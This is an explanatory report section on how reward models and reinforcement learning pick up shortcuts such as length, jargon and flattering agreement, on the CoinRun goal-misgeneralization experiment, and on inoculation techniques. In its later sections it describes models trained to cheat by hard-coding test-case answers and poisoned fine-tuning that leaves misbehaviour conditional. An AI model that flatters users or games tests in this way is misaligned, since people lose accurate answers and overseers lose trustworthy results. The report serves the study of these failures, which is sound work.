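A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to raise that score. A shortcut in the reward model can therefore spread to any language model trained with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for five shortcuts: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement.

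For each feature, the study used 100 questions and rewrote responses to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Each pair received three human judgements. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

They then looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. These patterns are much weaker than the one in MNLI, where overlap predicted the correct label nine times out of ten, but the reward models exaggerated them. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

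The remedy was to add training pairs in which the exaggerated response is labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. So part of the failure came from a gap in the training data. Most of the disagreement remained, and it could come from too few counter-examples, from the model, or from people disagreeing among themselves. A transfer test would need responses that are naturally long or flattering, since a model could learn to recognise signs that a response has been rewritten.

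Agreement is the hardest of these features to inoculate against, because agreeing is often right. If every counter-example penalizes agreement, the model may learn to contradict people who are correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allowed for this by labelling whether each claim in three collections of human preferences deserved agreement. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable response only slightly, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For invalid moral claims, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

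A general shortage of disagreement in the data is therefore too simple an explanation for why models flatter users. The explanation depends on which dataset a developer used and which claims it contains.

### Reinforcement learning favours easy features too

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does instead of from correct answers. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text when the target feature was present and negative text when it wasn't. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of 10. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

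Extractability again predicted which feature the model used, and target features that were harder to extract required more counter-examples. With the easiest target feature, GPT-2 got high rewards on prompts containing only the spurious feature, even with no counter-examples in training. For three harder tasks, counter-examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

Success on those prompts didn't guarantee that the model had learned the intended rule. Results were mixed on target-only prompts, which never appeared in training, and in most tasks more counter-examples didn't reliably help. In the task that needed 50%, the reward also dropped sharply when both features were present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time, which is the "always no" rule from the earlier dose curves. This problem was worse here than in supervised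 training.

The experiment used small models and one spurious feature at a time. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the published results probably make the training look more reliable than it was. Anyone using the training for diagnosis should count the failed runs.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known version of this test on an agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

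In this report's terms, running to the end of the level is the heuristic and getting the coin is the target. Ordinary levels reward both equally because the coin is at the end, so a level with the coin somewhere else is a counter-example.

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random, and tested all of them with the coin moved. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as failing at the game, and one that reached the end without the coin as pursuing the wrong goal. Agents pursued the wrong goal less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose. The agents could learn to go for the coin, so the original failure came largely from a gap in the training levels.

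This experiment mixed moved-coin levels into training, whereas inoculation would continue training the failed agent on a few of them. Two difficulties are specific to agents. First, an agent learns from a moved coin only if it sometimes reaches it, so out of 100 fine-tuning levels, far fewer may be useful. Second, if the coin usually lies on the way to the end, "run to the end and touch any coin you pass" gets nearly as much reward as the intended rule, so a transfer test should put the coin well off the direct route.

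### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a newer technique with almost the same name but a different purpose. The 2025 post *Inoculation prompting* introduces two papers on it, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues. Training a model on programming solutions that hard-code the answers to test cases would normally teach it to cheat. With this technique, researchers keep those solutions but change the training prompts to ask for code that passes only the given tests. The model then cheats less when given an ordinary prompt.

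The proposed explanation is that the prompt already makes cheating likely, so training does less to make cheating the model's default behavior. The two groups also used the method against flattery, toxic language and reliance on a spurious cue in sentiment classification.

Unlike inoculation by fine-tuning, inoculation prompting adds no counter-examples and doesn't show whether a failure comes from the training data or the model. It can also make a model worse at following instructions. When Wichers and colleagues used such prompts with data that had no bad behaviour in it, this happened on one dataset but not on another.

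With both techniques, the old behaviour may persist under some conditions. A model trained to misbehave only on request may still misbehave when asked, and Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that contrasting data can make a behaviour conditional instead of removing it. An inoculated model or agent therefore needs testing in the settings where it first failed, with the original prompts and formats, as well as on items that resemble the added examples.
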